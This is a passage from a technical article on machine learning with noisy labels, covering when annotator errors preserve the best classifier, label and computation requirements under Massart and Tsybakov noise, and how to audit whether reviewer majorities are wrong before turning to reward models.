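| MNIST, small network | 98.99% | 98.00% | 91.34% | 84.86% | 9.08% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10, DINOv2 features | 99.25% | 99.11% | 95.50% | 76.91% | 10.13% | 0.92% |

Accuracy starts to fall before the noise rate reaches 90% because the differences between class probabilities become too small to detect with limited data. At 85% noise, they are 5.6% of their true size. At 95%, the correct label is the least common one, so the models learn to predict other labels.

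Zhu and colleagues also prove that evenly spread errors are the only kind that preserves the top answer for every clean posterior. Their proof starts with the case where all K classes are equally likely. The noise must leave them tied, or it would change the top answer for some posterior close to the tie. Every column of the confusion matrix must therefore sum to 1. Next, suppose class i is impossible and the other classes are equally likely. These must also stay tied, and the noisy probability of each other class j is (1 − Eij)/(K − 1), so class i's errors must fall evenly on the others. Since both the rows and the columns sum to 1, every class must then have the same error rate. For two classes, this condition is the same as label-independent flips.

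### Errors that favour some rivals or some inputs

A particular problem may tolerate uneven errors if its classes never come close to a tie. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) studies noise that confuses each class with only s rivals. If the clean label is certain and a fraction ρ of labels are wrong, spread evenly over those rivals, the correct class gets 1 − ρ of the labels and each rival gets ρ/s. The correct class remains the most likely answer while ρ is below s/(s + 1), which is one half when there is a single rival.

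They tested this on CIFAR-10 with several methods designed for noisy labels. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, CleanLab, which removes apparently mislabeled examples before training.

| Rivals per class | Predicted limit | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88.41% | 83.39% | 21.74% | 4.51% |
| 2 | 67% | 88.89% | 86.27% | 73.06% | 7.96% |
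| 5 | 83% | 88.87% | 86.66% | 81.73% | 50.69% |

Each collapse occurs where the formula predicts. Oyen and colleagues apply the same limit to overlapping classes, where it can be far too high. In the example where the reviewer mistakes each verdict for only one other, the limit would be 50%, but the most likely answer changes once the error rate exceeds 14.3%.

Errors can also concentrate on particular inputs. If a share m of the labels at an input is wrong, the noise can lower the top answer's probability by at most m and raise another answer's by at most m, so it can overturn a lead of at most 2m. Averaged over all inputs, the best classifier for the noisy labels has an excess risk of at most twice the share of wrong labels. Concentrated errors can come close to this bound. Suppose every clean label is certain, one class makes up a fifth of the data, and the reviewer mislabels 51% of that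 class as the same other class. Only 10.2% of all labels are wrong, but the learner loses 20 points of accuracy. The same number of errors spread evenly over all inputs would not reduce its accuracy.

Oyen and colleagues saw this effect in experiments on artificial data. A small network stayed accurate under evenly spread label errors almost up to the predicted limit. But when they mainly mislabeled points whose true class was much more likely than the next most likely class, accuracy fell markedly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong. The type of noise also mattered in Zhu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. With half the labels wrong, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features reached 99.11% accuracy when the errors were even, but only 74.67% when they depended on the image.

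### Relative signal strength

The overall error rate is thus a poor guide to whether the top answer survives. Relative signal strength measures instead how much of the top answer's lead remains at each input. For each class j, take its distance behind the leader in the noisy posterior and divide by its distance behind the leader in the clean one. The relative signal strength is the smallest of these ratios:

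M(x) = minⱼ (max η̃(x) − η̃j(x)) / (max η(x) − ηj(x)).

Zhu and colleagues treat 0/0 as infinite, so a class with the highest probability in both posteriors doesn't affect the minimum. With two classes and label-independent flips, the only remaining ratio is |η̃ − 1/2| / |η − 1/2|, which equals 1 − 2ρ(x) by the identity used to derive the one-half result.

In one of the paper's examples with three classes, the clean posterior is (0, 1, 0) and the noisy one is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Class 2 leads in both, but its lead over class 1 shrinks from 1 to 0.3 and its lead over class 3 from 1 to 0.5. The signal strength is the smallest ratio of noisy lead to clean lead, which here is 0.3. If the noisy leader isn't a clean leader, its ratio has a zero numerator and a positive denominator, so the signal strength is zero. This happened when the reviewer mistook acceptable answers for incomplete ones.

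One noisy posterior can be closer to the clean one than another, yet have a weaker signal. In another example, the clean posterior is (0.05, 0.70, 0.25) and the two noisy versions are (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.60, 0.30). The second is much closer by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions (0.03 against 0.32), but its signal strength is slightly lower (0.67 against 0.69). The first version swaps the probabilities of the two less likely classes, which would ruin a probability estimate but weakens the most likely class's lead less than the second version does.

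### Why ignoring the noise is nearly optimal in the worst case

Consider all the problems in which the signal strength exceeds κ on all but a share ε of the inputs. Zhu and colleagues show that with n noisy labels, for large enough n, every learning method has an expected excess risk on some such problem of at least

((K − 1)/K) · ε + c / (κ√n),

where c doesn't depend on n or κ. A learner that ignores the noise picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements. If the candidates include the best classifier for the noisy labels, its expected excess risk is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

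ε + C · √(V/n) / κ,

where C is a constant and V measures how rich the set of candidates is.

The first term in the lower bound comes from an input that makes up a share ε of the data and always gets the same noisy label, whatever its clean label. If the clean label is equally likely to be any of the K classes, every guess is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, no matter how many noisy labels are collected. The second term is the usual error from learning with limited data, divided by κ as in the earlier two-class bound. Halving κ has the same effect on this term as quartering the number of noisy labels.

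In these two bounds, ε also covers inputs where the clean and noisy top answers agree but the signal is weak. A learner could get these right with enough data. Zhu and colleagues give another upper bound that assumes the share of inputs with signal strength at most κ is no more than ε + Aκ^α for every κ above zero, where A and α are positive constants. The remaining error is then at most ε, which can now be just the share of inputs where the top answers differ. The rest of the bound shrinks more slowly than before, at n^(−α/(2 + 2α)) up to logarithmic factors. Even ε can overstate the increase in error, since choosing "incomplete" over "acceptable" in the earlier example adds only 5 points to the error rate on those answers.

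The upper and lower bounds have nearly the same form, so no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee than ignoring the noise. Their first terms differ by the amount a learner would gain by knowing where the noisy labels are useless and guessing at random there. The constants in the second terms differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so the bounds show how the error scales but are of little use for estimating how many labels a company needs.

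The result also doesn't show that ignoring the noise is best on a problem with known structure, because its worst case allows the marks on the bad inputs to be unrelated to the truth. A company that knows its reviewer's confusion matrix can do better. Suppose the reviewer mistakes 20% of acceptable answers for incomplete ones and makes no other errors. A noisy posterior of (0.36, 0.49, 0.15) then gives true probabilities of η1 = 0.36/0.8 = 0.45 for acceptable and η2 = 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.40 for incomplete. The correction restores acceptable as the top answer, whereas a learner that ignored the noise would choose incomplete even with unlimited data.

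### The CIFAR-N experiment

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested the noise-ignoring approach on human mistakes. They used CIFAR-10N, which has 10 classes, and CIFAR-100N, which has 100. Wei and colleagues introduced both datasets in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2022), pairing 50,000 training photographs with labels from crowd workers. For CIFAR-10N, *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) gives error rates of 9.03% for the majority vote of three workers and 40.21% for the "worst" labels, which use a wrong answer if any worker gave one. On CIFAR-100N, 40.20% of labels are wrong. People's errors aren't evenly spread; annotators most often mistake a class for a similar one, according to *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026).

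Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to fixed features, as in their test with random errors. The table compares their results with those of ProMix, which tries to pick out correctly labeled examples and was then the leading method on most of the benchmark.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10N, majority | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, DINOv2 features | 99.25% | 98.69% | 95.71% | 92.85% | 83.17% |
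| Linear, features learned from CIFAR images | 92.48% | 91.78% | 87.84% | 69.88% | 57.95% |
| ProMix | – | 97.65% | 96.34% | – | 73.79% |

With DINOv2 features, the noise-ignoring classifier set a record on five of the six sets of human labels, but ProMix stayed ahead on the "worst" set. These results depended largely on DINOv2, since the same approach did worse than ProMix on all six sets when it used features learned only from the CIFAR images. Even with DINOv2 features, ignoring the noise wasn't always best, as training with a sigmoid loss raised accuracy on the "worst" labels to 96.66%.

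Zhu and colleagues also compared linear classifiers trained on clean and "worst" labels, and conjectured that the top answers differ on at most 4% of images. The estimate is rough because it relies on the classifiers' own probabilities, but it is consistent with the 3.54-point drop in accuracy.

Keeping the features fixed was essential. With a smaller version of DINOv2, the linear classifier scored 91.14% when trained on the "worst" labels, but training the whole network further on those labels reduced this to 67.42%. The same extra training improved accuracy when the labels were clean. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports only 61.82% for a network trained on the "worst" labels with the standard loss. Large networks can memorise individual wrong labels, which makes them predict even new noisy labels badly. Their noisy excess risk is then high,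 so a bound based on it guarantees little.

Later work has improved on the noise-ignoring approach. In *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) added a term to the training loss that gives less weight to examples whose labels are implausible according to the model's predictions. They tested it with five learning methods, including the noise-ignoring classifier, on six benchmarks, and accuracy rose in every combination they tested, by up to 3.39%. Features have also improved: in tests with clean labels, *DINOv3* (2025) reports 96.0% on CIFAR-100 for a linear classifier on DINOv3 features, up from 94.5% with DINOv2. But wrong labels still reduce accuracy even when the features are good. With DINOv2 features, Zhu and colleagues' classifier was 9.7 points less accurate when trained on CIFAR-100N than on clean labels.

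## How much data and computation does the boundary take?

If noisy labels identify the Bayes classifier, a learner with unlimited labels and computing time could find it. A company buying labels also needs to know how many it must buy, and whether any algorithm can find the boundary from them in a reasonable time. For some problems, an affordable number of labels contains enough information to find the boundary, but no known algorithm can do so quickly.

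### Counting votes

Suppose the company collects k independent marks on answers of one kind and adopts the majority verdict. The majority is wrong only if the share of 1s misses its expected value η̃ by at least |η̃ − 1/2|. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages that Diochnos gives in two-sided form, the probability of this is at most e^(−2k(η̃ − 1/2)²). To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, it is therefore enough to have

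k ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(η̃ − 1/2)²).

For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3. The table compares the original reviewer with one who never errs.

| Kind of answer | Distance of η̃ from 1/2 | Marks needed | Marks needed without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short factual answers | 0.36 | 12 | 8 |
| B: practical advice | 0.04 | about 940 | 38 |
| C: replies to vague requests | 0.06 | about 420 | 150 |
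| D: long technical proofs | 0.047 | about 680 | 7 |

A flip rate of ρ multiplies the number of marks needed by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 25 for practical advice and 100 for proofs. If the flip rate on proofs rose from 45% to 49%, the company would need about 17,000 marks for proofs, and at 49.9% it would need about 1.7 million.

Hoeffding's inequality tends to overestimate the number of marks needed. A normal approximation gives about 420 marks for practical advice and 300 for proofs, but these numbers also grow as 1/(η̃ − 1/2)² as η̃ approaches one half. To be 95% sure of all four verdicts at once, the company can allow each a 1.25% chance of error. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a total of about 3,000 marks.

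The count assumes the marks come from different answers of the same kind and that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. If a reviewer repeats the same mistake, ten marks on one proof give no more information than one.

### When inputs rarely repeat

Most real inputs occur only once, so a learner can't take a majority vote over repeated labels of each one. It has to choose a rule from some class, such as all linear classifiers, and use each label to help predict the labels of other inputs. The number of labels it needs depends on the richness of the class, usually measured by the VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, d is the number of features plus one.

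The number also depends on how often the noisy posterior comes close to one half. Learning theorists usually assume that a target rule determines the correct label of every input. Under Massart noise, the flip rate can vary arbitrarily with the input but never exceeds a cap ρmax below one half. The noisy posterior then stays at least 1/2 − ρmax away from one half. The running example fits this definition if we treat the Bayes classifier's predictions as the correct labels. The flip rates are then 14%, 46%, 44% and 45.3%, so ρmax is 46%.

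For Massart noise, Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, give a sufficient number of labels proportional to

d · log(1/ε) / ((1 − 2ρmax)² · ε),

where ε is the noisy excess risk the learner will accept. Apart from the logarithm, halving ε only doubles the number of labels.

Tsybakov noise allows flip rates arbitrarily close to one half, provided that few inputs have them. For some constants A > 0 and α between 0 and 1, and for every t > 0,

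P(|η̃(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ A · t^(α/(1−α)).

Massart noise requires the noisy posterior to stay a minimum distance from one half at every input, while Tsybakov noise only requires inputs with posteriors near one half to be rare. The synthetic experiment by Menon and colleagues, in which the flip rate rose to one half at a straight line, satisfies the Tsybakov condition with α = 1/2. For small t, the fraction of points with a noisy posterior within t of one half is only about 0.8t. No fixed number of noisy labels per point would let a majority vote reliably classify every point, but a learner can get the hardest points wrong and still have a low overall error because they are rare.

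*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) settled how many labels this takes. The best achievable noisy excess risk with n labels is proportional to (d/n)^(1/(2−α)), leaving aside a term for the desired confidence. Earlier upper and lower bounds had differed by a logarithmic factor for twenty years. Halving the excess risk takes about 2.8 times as many labels when α = 1/2, nearly 4 times when α is close to 0 and just over twice when α is close to 1. The method divides the inputs into regions with roughly similar noise levels and looks for a rule that meets an error limit in each, but the theorem does not bound the computing time this takes.

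### Efficient algorithms stop near the cap

With enough labels, the learner could choose the linear classifier that disagrees with the fewest of them, but finding it is hard when there are many features. Without noise, linear programming finds a perfect linear classifier quickly. Efficient methods also exist when every label has the same chance of being flipped.

Massart noise is much harder. According to Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Robert Sloan asked in 1988 whether a special kind of linear classifier could be learned efficiently under this noise. Until 2019, no known efficient algorithm could guarantee even 49% error when the noise rate was capped at 1%. That year, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found one with error at most ρmax + ε for any distribution of inputs, where ρmax is the cap on the noise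 rate. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a power of the number of features and of 1/ε.

Diochnos points out that this error is the rate of disagreement with the noisy labels. The lowest possible rate is the average flip rate, which can be far below the cap. Suppose the correct verdicts follow a linear rule, and the reviewer is always right on 99% of answers but errs 40% of the time on the other 1%. The best linear classifier disagrees with 0.4% of the marks. The efficient algorithm guarantees only that disagreement is at most about 40%, and a classifier at that limit would give the wrong verdict on about 40% of answers.

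### Statistical-query lower bounds

A statistical-query algorithm has access only to approximate averages, not to individual examples. Each query specifies a bounded function of the input and label, such as whether an answer is both long and marked 1, and returns the function's average to within a tolerance τ. About 1/τ² examples are enough to answer one query, for the same reason that the vote counts grow with the inverse square of the margin.

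Diakonikolas and Kane proved that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error below a certain constant multiple of the cap. Nasser and Tiegel extended this to the cap itself, showing that an algorithm that gets below it needs a number of queries, or a precision, that grows faster than any power of the number of features. This holds even when nearly all labels are free of noise and the best possible error shrinks towards zero as features are added. The 2019 algorithm can be written in terms of statistical queries, so its guarantee is essentially the best possible for an efficient algorithm of this type.

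In the proof, the boundary depends on one hidden direction among many. The inputs follow a bell curve in every other direction. Along the hidden direction, inputs labeled 1 and inputs labeled 0 have different distributions, but both nearly match the bell curve in mean, spread and many higher moments. A share ρmax of the inputs are labeled 0, and almost all of these lie in intervals that contain no inputs labeled 1. Predicting 0 on those intervals and 1 elsewhere is almost always right, while always predicting 1 has an error rate of ρmax. To do better than always predicting 1, a learner must find the hidden direction, but simple averages show almost no trace of it.

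A polynomial can separate several intervals, which a single straight boundary can't do. The proof therefore uses products of the original features as additional features, so that the polynomial becomes a linear classifier over the expanded set.

Most known learning methods use the data only through averages or can be rewritten to do so. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) includes gradient methods among them. The bounds also cover learners whose output is not a linear classifier, so training a larger network with one of these methods does not avoid the bounds.

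Statistical-query lower bounds do not rule out methods that use individual examples in some other way. For example, Gaussian elimination can efficiently learn parities, which are rules that depend on whether a sum of bits is odd or even, from noise-free labels, but no statistical-query algorithm can. For linear classifiers with Massart noise, however, separate hardness results based on cryptographic assumptions also suggest that no efficient method can achieve an error much below the cap on the noise rate.

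The bounds also describe the worst distribution of inputs, so a particular company's problem may be easier. For example, Zhu and colleagues' linear classifier on DINOv2 features stayed accurate even when half of its training labels were wrong. Those errors were evenly spread, which makes the problem easier, but the features probably helped too.

### Easier inputs and easier noise

Under Massart noise, efficient algorithms can get within ε of the best possible error if the inputs follow a bell curve in every direction and the linear boundary passes through the centre, which makes the two classes equally common. For other linear boundaries, the known running time is about d^(log(1/ε)), where d is the number of features. This grows faster than any fixed power of d as ε shrinks, and a statistical-query lower bound matches it.

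A company might not know whether its inputs have this shape. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that either rejects the data or outputs a classifier with a certificate that its error is close to the best possible for a linear classifier. The algorithm rarely rejects data that satisfy the assumptions, and adding the test doesn't change the general type of running time. But the certificate concerns error on the noisy labels, so it can't establish that the reviewer is right more often than wrong.

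*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for inputs that all lie at least a minimum distance from the boundary. The algorithm needs close to the fewest labels that any efficient method is believed to need. When inputs don't follow a bell curve, *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* identifies only one known kind of efficient learner that approaches the best possible error for general linear boundaries under Massart noise. These learners use comparisons between inputs as well as labels.

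Structure in the noise can also help. The hardness results don't apply to the Isotron because it relies on the assumption that the clean posterior and the flip rates depend on the same linear score. But Menon and colleagues use a weak guarantee for its variant. The bound on squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of labels, up to a logarithmic factor, and the bound on noisy excess risk in inverse proportion to the sixth root. Halving the bound on excess risk therefore takes about 64 times as many labels.

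### When the model class misses the boundary

A learner with unlimited data and computing time can still fail if its class of rules is too narrow. Suppose the company accepts or rejects answers by length alone, using a single cut-off. Factual answers are the shortest, followed by practical advice, replies to vague requests and proofs. No cut-off can reject only the replies to vague requests, so every cut-off will get some answers wrong.

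Accepting everything adds 5 points to the true error rate and 3 points to the rate of disagreement with the marks. Rejecting the proofs and accepting only factual answers and practical advice adds 23.5 points to the true error rate but only 2.35 points to the disagreement rate. The learner therefore rejects the proofs, however many marks it has. The marks are still enough to determine the right verdict for each kind, but the noise makes the worse compromise look better.

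In an appendix, Menon and colleagues show how the same thing happens inside a linear model. They use the unhinged loss, which is 1 − v for label 1 and 1 + v for label 0, where v is the score. Its two parts always sum to 2, so it belongs to the losses that tolerate varying flip rates when the learner can choose each score freely. In a linear model with weights of fixed length, the best weights point in the direction of

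E[(1 − 2ρ(X)) · (2η(X) − 1) · X].

With clean labels, the factor 1 − 2ρ(X) would be missing. Noise therefore reduces the influence of the inputs with the most errors, and other inputs can outweigh them. For example, suppose half the answers have features (2, 0) and are acceptable, and the other half have features (1, −2) and are flawed. Clean labels give weights proportional to (1, 2). The scores are then 2 for the first kind and −3 for the second, so both classifications are correct. If the reviewer errs on 40% of the first kind and never on the second, the weights become proportional to (−0.6, 2). The first kind now scores −1.2 and is rejected, although the reviewer marks 60% of these answers acceptable.

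According to Menon and colleagues, Long and Servedio showed in 2008 that minimising a standard type of convex loss over linear models can produce a classifier no better than random guessing, even when every label has the same chance of being flipped. In a small example modelled on theirs, a quarter of acceptable answers have features (40, 0), a quarter have (1, 5) and half have (1, −1). Flawed answers are equally common and have the same features with the signs reversed, so the first feature alone separates the two classes perfectly.

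Suppose now that 10% of labels are flipped at random and the model minimises logistic loss with unlimited data. The best weights are about (0.063, 0.184), which give the three kinds of acceptable answer scores of 2.52, 0.98 and −0.12. The model rejects the third kind and accepts its flawed mirror image, so it is wrong half the time. The first weight stays small because a larger one would give answers at (40, 0) far too high a score, and logistic loss penalises overconfident scores when labels are noisy. The model therefore relies on the second feature, which is negative for the acceptable answers at (1, −1).

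A model trained with the unhinged loss classifies all of these answers correctly, because a constant flip rate reduces the influence of every input equally. A model trained with logistic loss also does so if it can assign a separate score to each kind of answer.

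## Do real annotators err less than half the time on every input?

The one-half result requires a flip rate below one half on every input, but studies of annotators usually report an average. Suppose a reviewer mislabels 10% of inputs overall. If the errors are spread thinly enough, the flip rate is below one half on every input. But if the reviewer is always wrong on a tenth of the inputs and always right on the rest, a learner copies the mistakes on that tenth. The learner could be wrong on nearly 20% of inputs if the flip rate is just above one half on those inputs and zero on the rest. An average error rate of 45% can still meet the condition, as long as the rate is below one half on every input.

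An item (one question with one answer) is majority-wrong if more than half of all annotators of a given kind would mislabel it. A classifier that can't tell similar items apart learns only from the average of their labels, so a few scattered majority-wrong items may do no harm, but a cluster of them changes the classifier's decision.

### Why the marks can't answer the question

Suppose 90% of reviewers approve an answer. Then 10% of the reviewers are wrong if the answer is acceptable, and 90% are wrong if it is flawed. With a thousand more votes from the same kind of reviewer, we could estimate η̃ more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which is the case. Oyen and colleagues note a related problem, which is that label noise generally looks the same as other uncertainty about labels, such as overlap between classes.

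The rate at which two independent reviewers agree, ρ² + (1 − ρ)², doesn't help either. It is the same for ρ and 1 − ρ, because reviewers also agree when they make the same mistake. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had expert scientists judge peer-review comments written by people and by AI systems. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a comment was correct for 85.8% of 908 comments. If every expert had the same independent error rate on every comment, that error rate would be either 7.7% or 92.3%. We can rule out 92.3% only because of what we already believe about scientists.

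The same problem affects any study that takes a majority vote as the truth. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians reviewed a model's answers to 79 questions about health records, and an automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched their majority on 96.2%. If two physicians made the same mistake, it would count as the correct answer. Finding items the majority got wrong requires many labels per item and a trusted answer from another source.

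### Two image datasets

Two older image datasets come close to this design, with the original CIFAR-10 labels as the trusted answers. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* reports that in CIFAR-10N a single worker was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote of three workers was wrong 9.03% of the time. Three votes are too few to establish what most workers would say, so the 9.03% is not the share of images that most workers would mislabel. If every image had an error rate of 17.7%, there would be no such images, yet at least two of the three workers would still err on about 8% of images.

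All three workers gave the same label on 60.27% of the 50,000 images and the correct label on 59.79%, so they were unanimously wrong on about 0.5%, or 240 images. Most workers might still label some of these 240 correctly. If 40% of workers would give an image the same wrong label and the rest would label it correctly, three randomly chosen workers would all get it wrong 6.4% of the time.

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected about 51 labels for each image in CIFAR-10H, enough to estimate an image's error rate to within about 14 percentage points. Results in *CROWDLAB* (2022) imply that the most common vote differs from the original label on about 77 of the 10,000 images, or 0.8%. The original label may be wrong on some of these images.

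Another analysis of the same votes is consistent with this figure. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives each image a score that exceeds 1 exactly when another label gets more votes than the original one. Only about 2% of images score above 0.7, so the original label is outvoted on at most about 2% of images.

The average annotator got 9.1% of labels wrong in a subset that *CROWDLAB* built mainly from the least accurate annotators, so the error rate over the whole dataset is probably lower. With an average error rate of 9.1%, a majority of annotators could be wrong on up to about 18% of images, far more than the 0.8% found. People rarely share a mistake about whether a photograph shows a frog or a ship, but this is weak evidence that they rarely share mistakes about technical proofs.

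### People who review AI answers

More recent evidence on medical answers is much less favourable. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers review chatbot responses to medical questions and mark the sections with factual errors. GPT-5 searched the same responses for errors. Medical experts then judged 834 sections, including very few where the reviewers had agreed with each other and with GPT-5.

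| | Expert found an error | Expert found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer marked an error | 117.1 | 21.6 |
| Reviewer marked no error | 585.9 | 109.4 |
| GPT-5 marked an error | 530 | 62 |
| GPT-5 marked no error | 173 | 69 |

The reviewers' counts include fractions because each section has equal weight, however many people reviewed it. If the experts were right, the reviewers missed 83% of the errors. For the average to be that high, more than half the votes must have been wrong on at least two thirds of the flawed sections, or about 470. As with CIFAR-10N, most sections had too few votes to show what a larger group would have decided.

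Within this pool, the votes gave almost no information about whether a section contained an error. Reviewers marked an error in 16.7% of the sections where the experts found one and in 16.5% of those where they didn't. This is partly because Cecil and Freedman left out most of the sections on which everyone agreed, so the 83% is not an estimate of how often reviewers miss errors in general. The selection also favours GPT-5, which missed 25% of the errors in the pool, because a natural error that both GPT-5 and every reviewer missed would never have reached an expert.

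The experts' verdicts are uncertain too. Two medical experts disagreed on 19% of the sections they both judged, and fact-checkers who consulted published sources rejected 21% of the errors experts had confirmed. The experts may also have been too ready to confirm errors, because almost every section came with a comment alleging one. But the reviewers did no better when judged against the fact-checkers, missing 84% of the errors they found.

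Experts can miss errors too. For *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI news reporting, fact-checkers re-examined over 200 claims that experts had marked true and a model judge had marked false. For 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. The 60% includes ambiguous claims, so it isn't the experts' error rate.

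### Three ways for a majority to go wrong

**Shared misconceptions** make annotators choose the same wrong answer. CIFAR-100N has one label per image and contains 500 streetcars, but workers used the label "streetcar" only about 200 times, so at least about 300 streetcars (60%) got another label. If these labels are typical, at least a fifth of the streetcars are images that most workers would mislabel. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* reports that the most common label was also wrong for pine trees and shrews. The tiny images may explain why workers were unsure, but pure guessing would have scattered their answers over many classes.

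**Material beyond the annotators' competence** can get a wrong majority label when annotators share a default. For example, reviewers who approve every proof in which they can't find a mistake will be right about the sound proofs but wrong about every flawed proof whose flaw they miss. If annotators instead guess between two labels, they err half the time, so their labels are uninformative.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions built for oversight research, offers some evidence that human judges have limited competence. On adversarial medical questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini outperformed the human baseline on nearly every measure. This shows that models can be better judges than the people who check them, but it doesn't show how often most of those people are wrong about a given question.

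**Answers that look better than they are** can mislead even competent annotators. Cecil and Freedman observe that errors in long responses are often subtle and surrounded by correct text, which is consistent with the reviewers missing errors far more often than they raised false alarms. Similarly, one word in the "all restrictions" claim makes a mostly accurate sentence false. A direct test would keep the error the same and vary how convincing the rest of the answer is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's trouble with its own programs in Zhang's test suggests that model judges may have the same weakness with code.

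### Labels from weaker models

A model that always gives the same label to the same item has a flip rate of either 0 or 1 on that item. Its average error rate therefore equals the share of items it gets wrong more than half the time, and having it label an item again provides no new information. Random sampling can vary the model's labels, but the most common label may still be wrong.

That share can be large. In *Trust Functions* (2026), by Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, two small models used as teachers answered 43.1% and 52.6% of multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly. Another teacher was right about 4% of the time on hard mathematics. A stronger model can still benefit from their labels if it learns patterns across many questions instead of copying each mistake. This fails if the mistakes also follow patterns it can learn.

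Training on the weak labels helped Qwen3-14B much more than OLMo2-13B. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.0%, close to the 87.0% it reached with correct labels. OLMo2-13B's accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.7%, compared with 81.2% with correct labels. The Qwen teacher was more accurate, but the OLMo teacher's errors may also have been more systematic.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained OLMo2-13B only on questions where two weak models agreed. It reached 76.7%, still well below the result with correct labels. This may be because the two weak models shared mistakes, though agreement also tends to select easier questions. Using a filter that predicted which weak labels were correct brought OLMo2-13B to 80.9%, but training the filter required correct labels for other questions.

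Models may also agree where people don't. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found that eight image classifiers were unanimous on 83.5% of CIFAR-10H images, while people were unanimous on only 35.7%. This exaggerates the difference, because 51 people have more chances to disagree than eight models. On a dataset of facial expressions with at most ten human votes per image, the models were unanimous on 56.3% of images and people on 28.0%. So a company can't rely on a panel of models to find the items its reviewers disagree on.

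### What an audit must sample

An audit needs a random sample of the items that the classifier will face. Checking only disputed items misses errors that nobody disputes. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, used gpt-5-mini as a judge to compare models' answers with reference answers. On 128,613 question-and-model pairs with closed answers, the judge disagreed with a simple text-matching program 2,682 times. An annotator checked 150 of these disagreements and found the judge correct in 91.3% of them. The study therefore estimates that the judge's error rate over all the pairs is 0.18%. That estimate assumes that the judge and the program never made the same mistake, which a sample of disagreements can't test.

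The trusted answers must also come from specialists with more time, a formal proof checker, or some other source better than more votes by the same kind of annotator. Even carefully prepared answers can be wrong. *FindTheFlaws* cites an estimate that between 74% and 100% of the answers in GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, are correct. If a trusted answer is wrong and the majority is right, the audit raises a false alarm that a second check can correct. If both are wrong in the same way, the audit misses the error.

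Suppose a share q of items is majority-wrong. The probability that a random sample of n items contains none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that q is below 1% after finding none, the company needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 items. If it finds one, it needs 473 items in total for the same conclusion, provided it has planned for that sample size in advance. An audit of 299 items can easily fail even when q is below 1%. At the 0.8% implied by CIFAR-10H, it would find no majority-wrong item only about 10% of the time.

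This calculation assumes that the company knows how most reviewers would label each item. If 60% of reviewers would mislabel an item, 150 marks are enough to detect this with 95% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality. Up to 5% of such items could still be missed, so the sample must grow from 299 to 314 items, which takes about 47,000 marks. The company can avoid collecting many of these by stopping early on items that nearly every reviewer labels correctly. Items with error rates closer to one half need even more marks, so in practice the audit can only bound the share of items on which the majority is clearly wrong.

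No finite sample can show that annotators err less than half the time on every input. Zhu and colleagues expect the best classifiers for clean and noisy labels to disagree on at least some inputs in most problems. By their bound, though, those inputs add no more to the excess risk than their share of all inputs, so if they make up at most 1% of inputs, they add at most one percentage point.

Majority-wrong answers may still be concentrated in one category, such as proofs. If proofs make up 2% of the company's answers, a random sample of 299 contains about six. If none of those six is majority-wrong, the company can conclude only that fewer than about 39% of proofs are. To get the 1% bound for proofs alone, it would have to audit 299 proofs.

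## What can a reward model recover from noisy comparisons, and is it enough?

Each label so far has judged a single answer, but reward models usually learn from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and chooses the better one. The model learns from many such choices to give every response a number, called its reward. Training then makes an AI system more likely to produce responses with high rewards.

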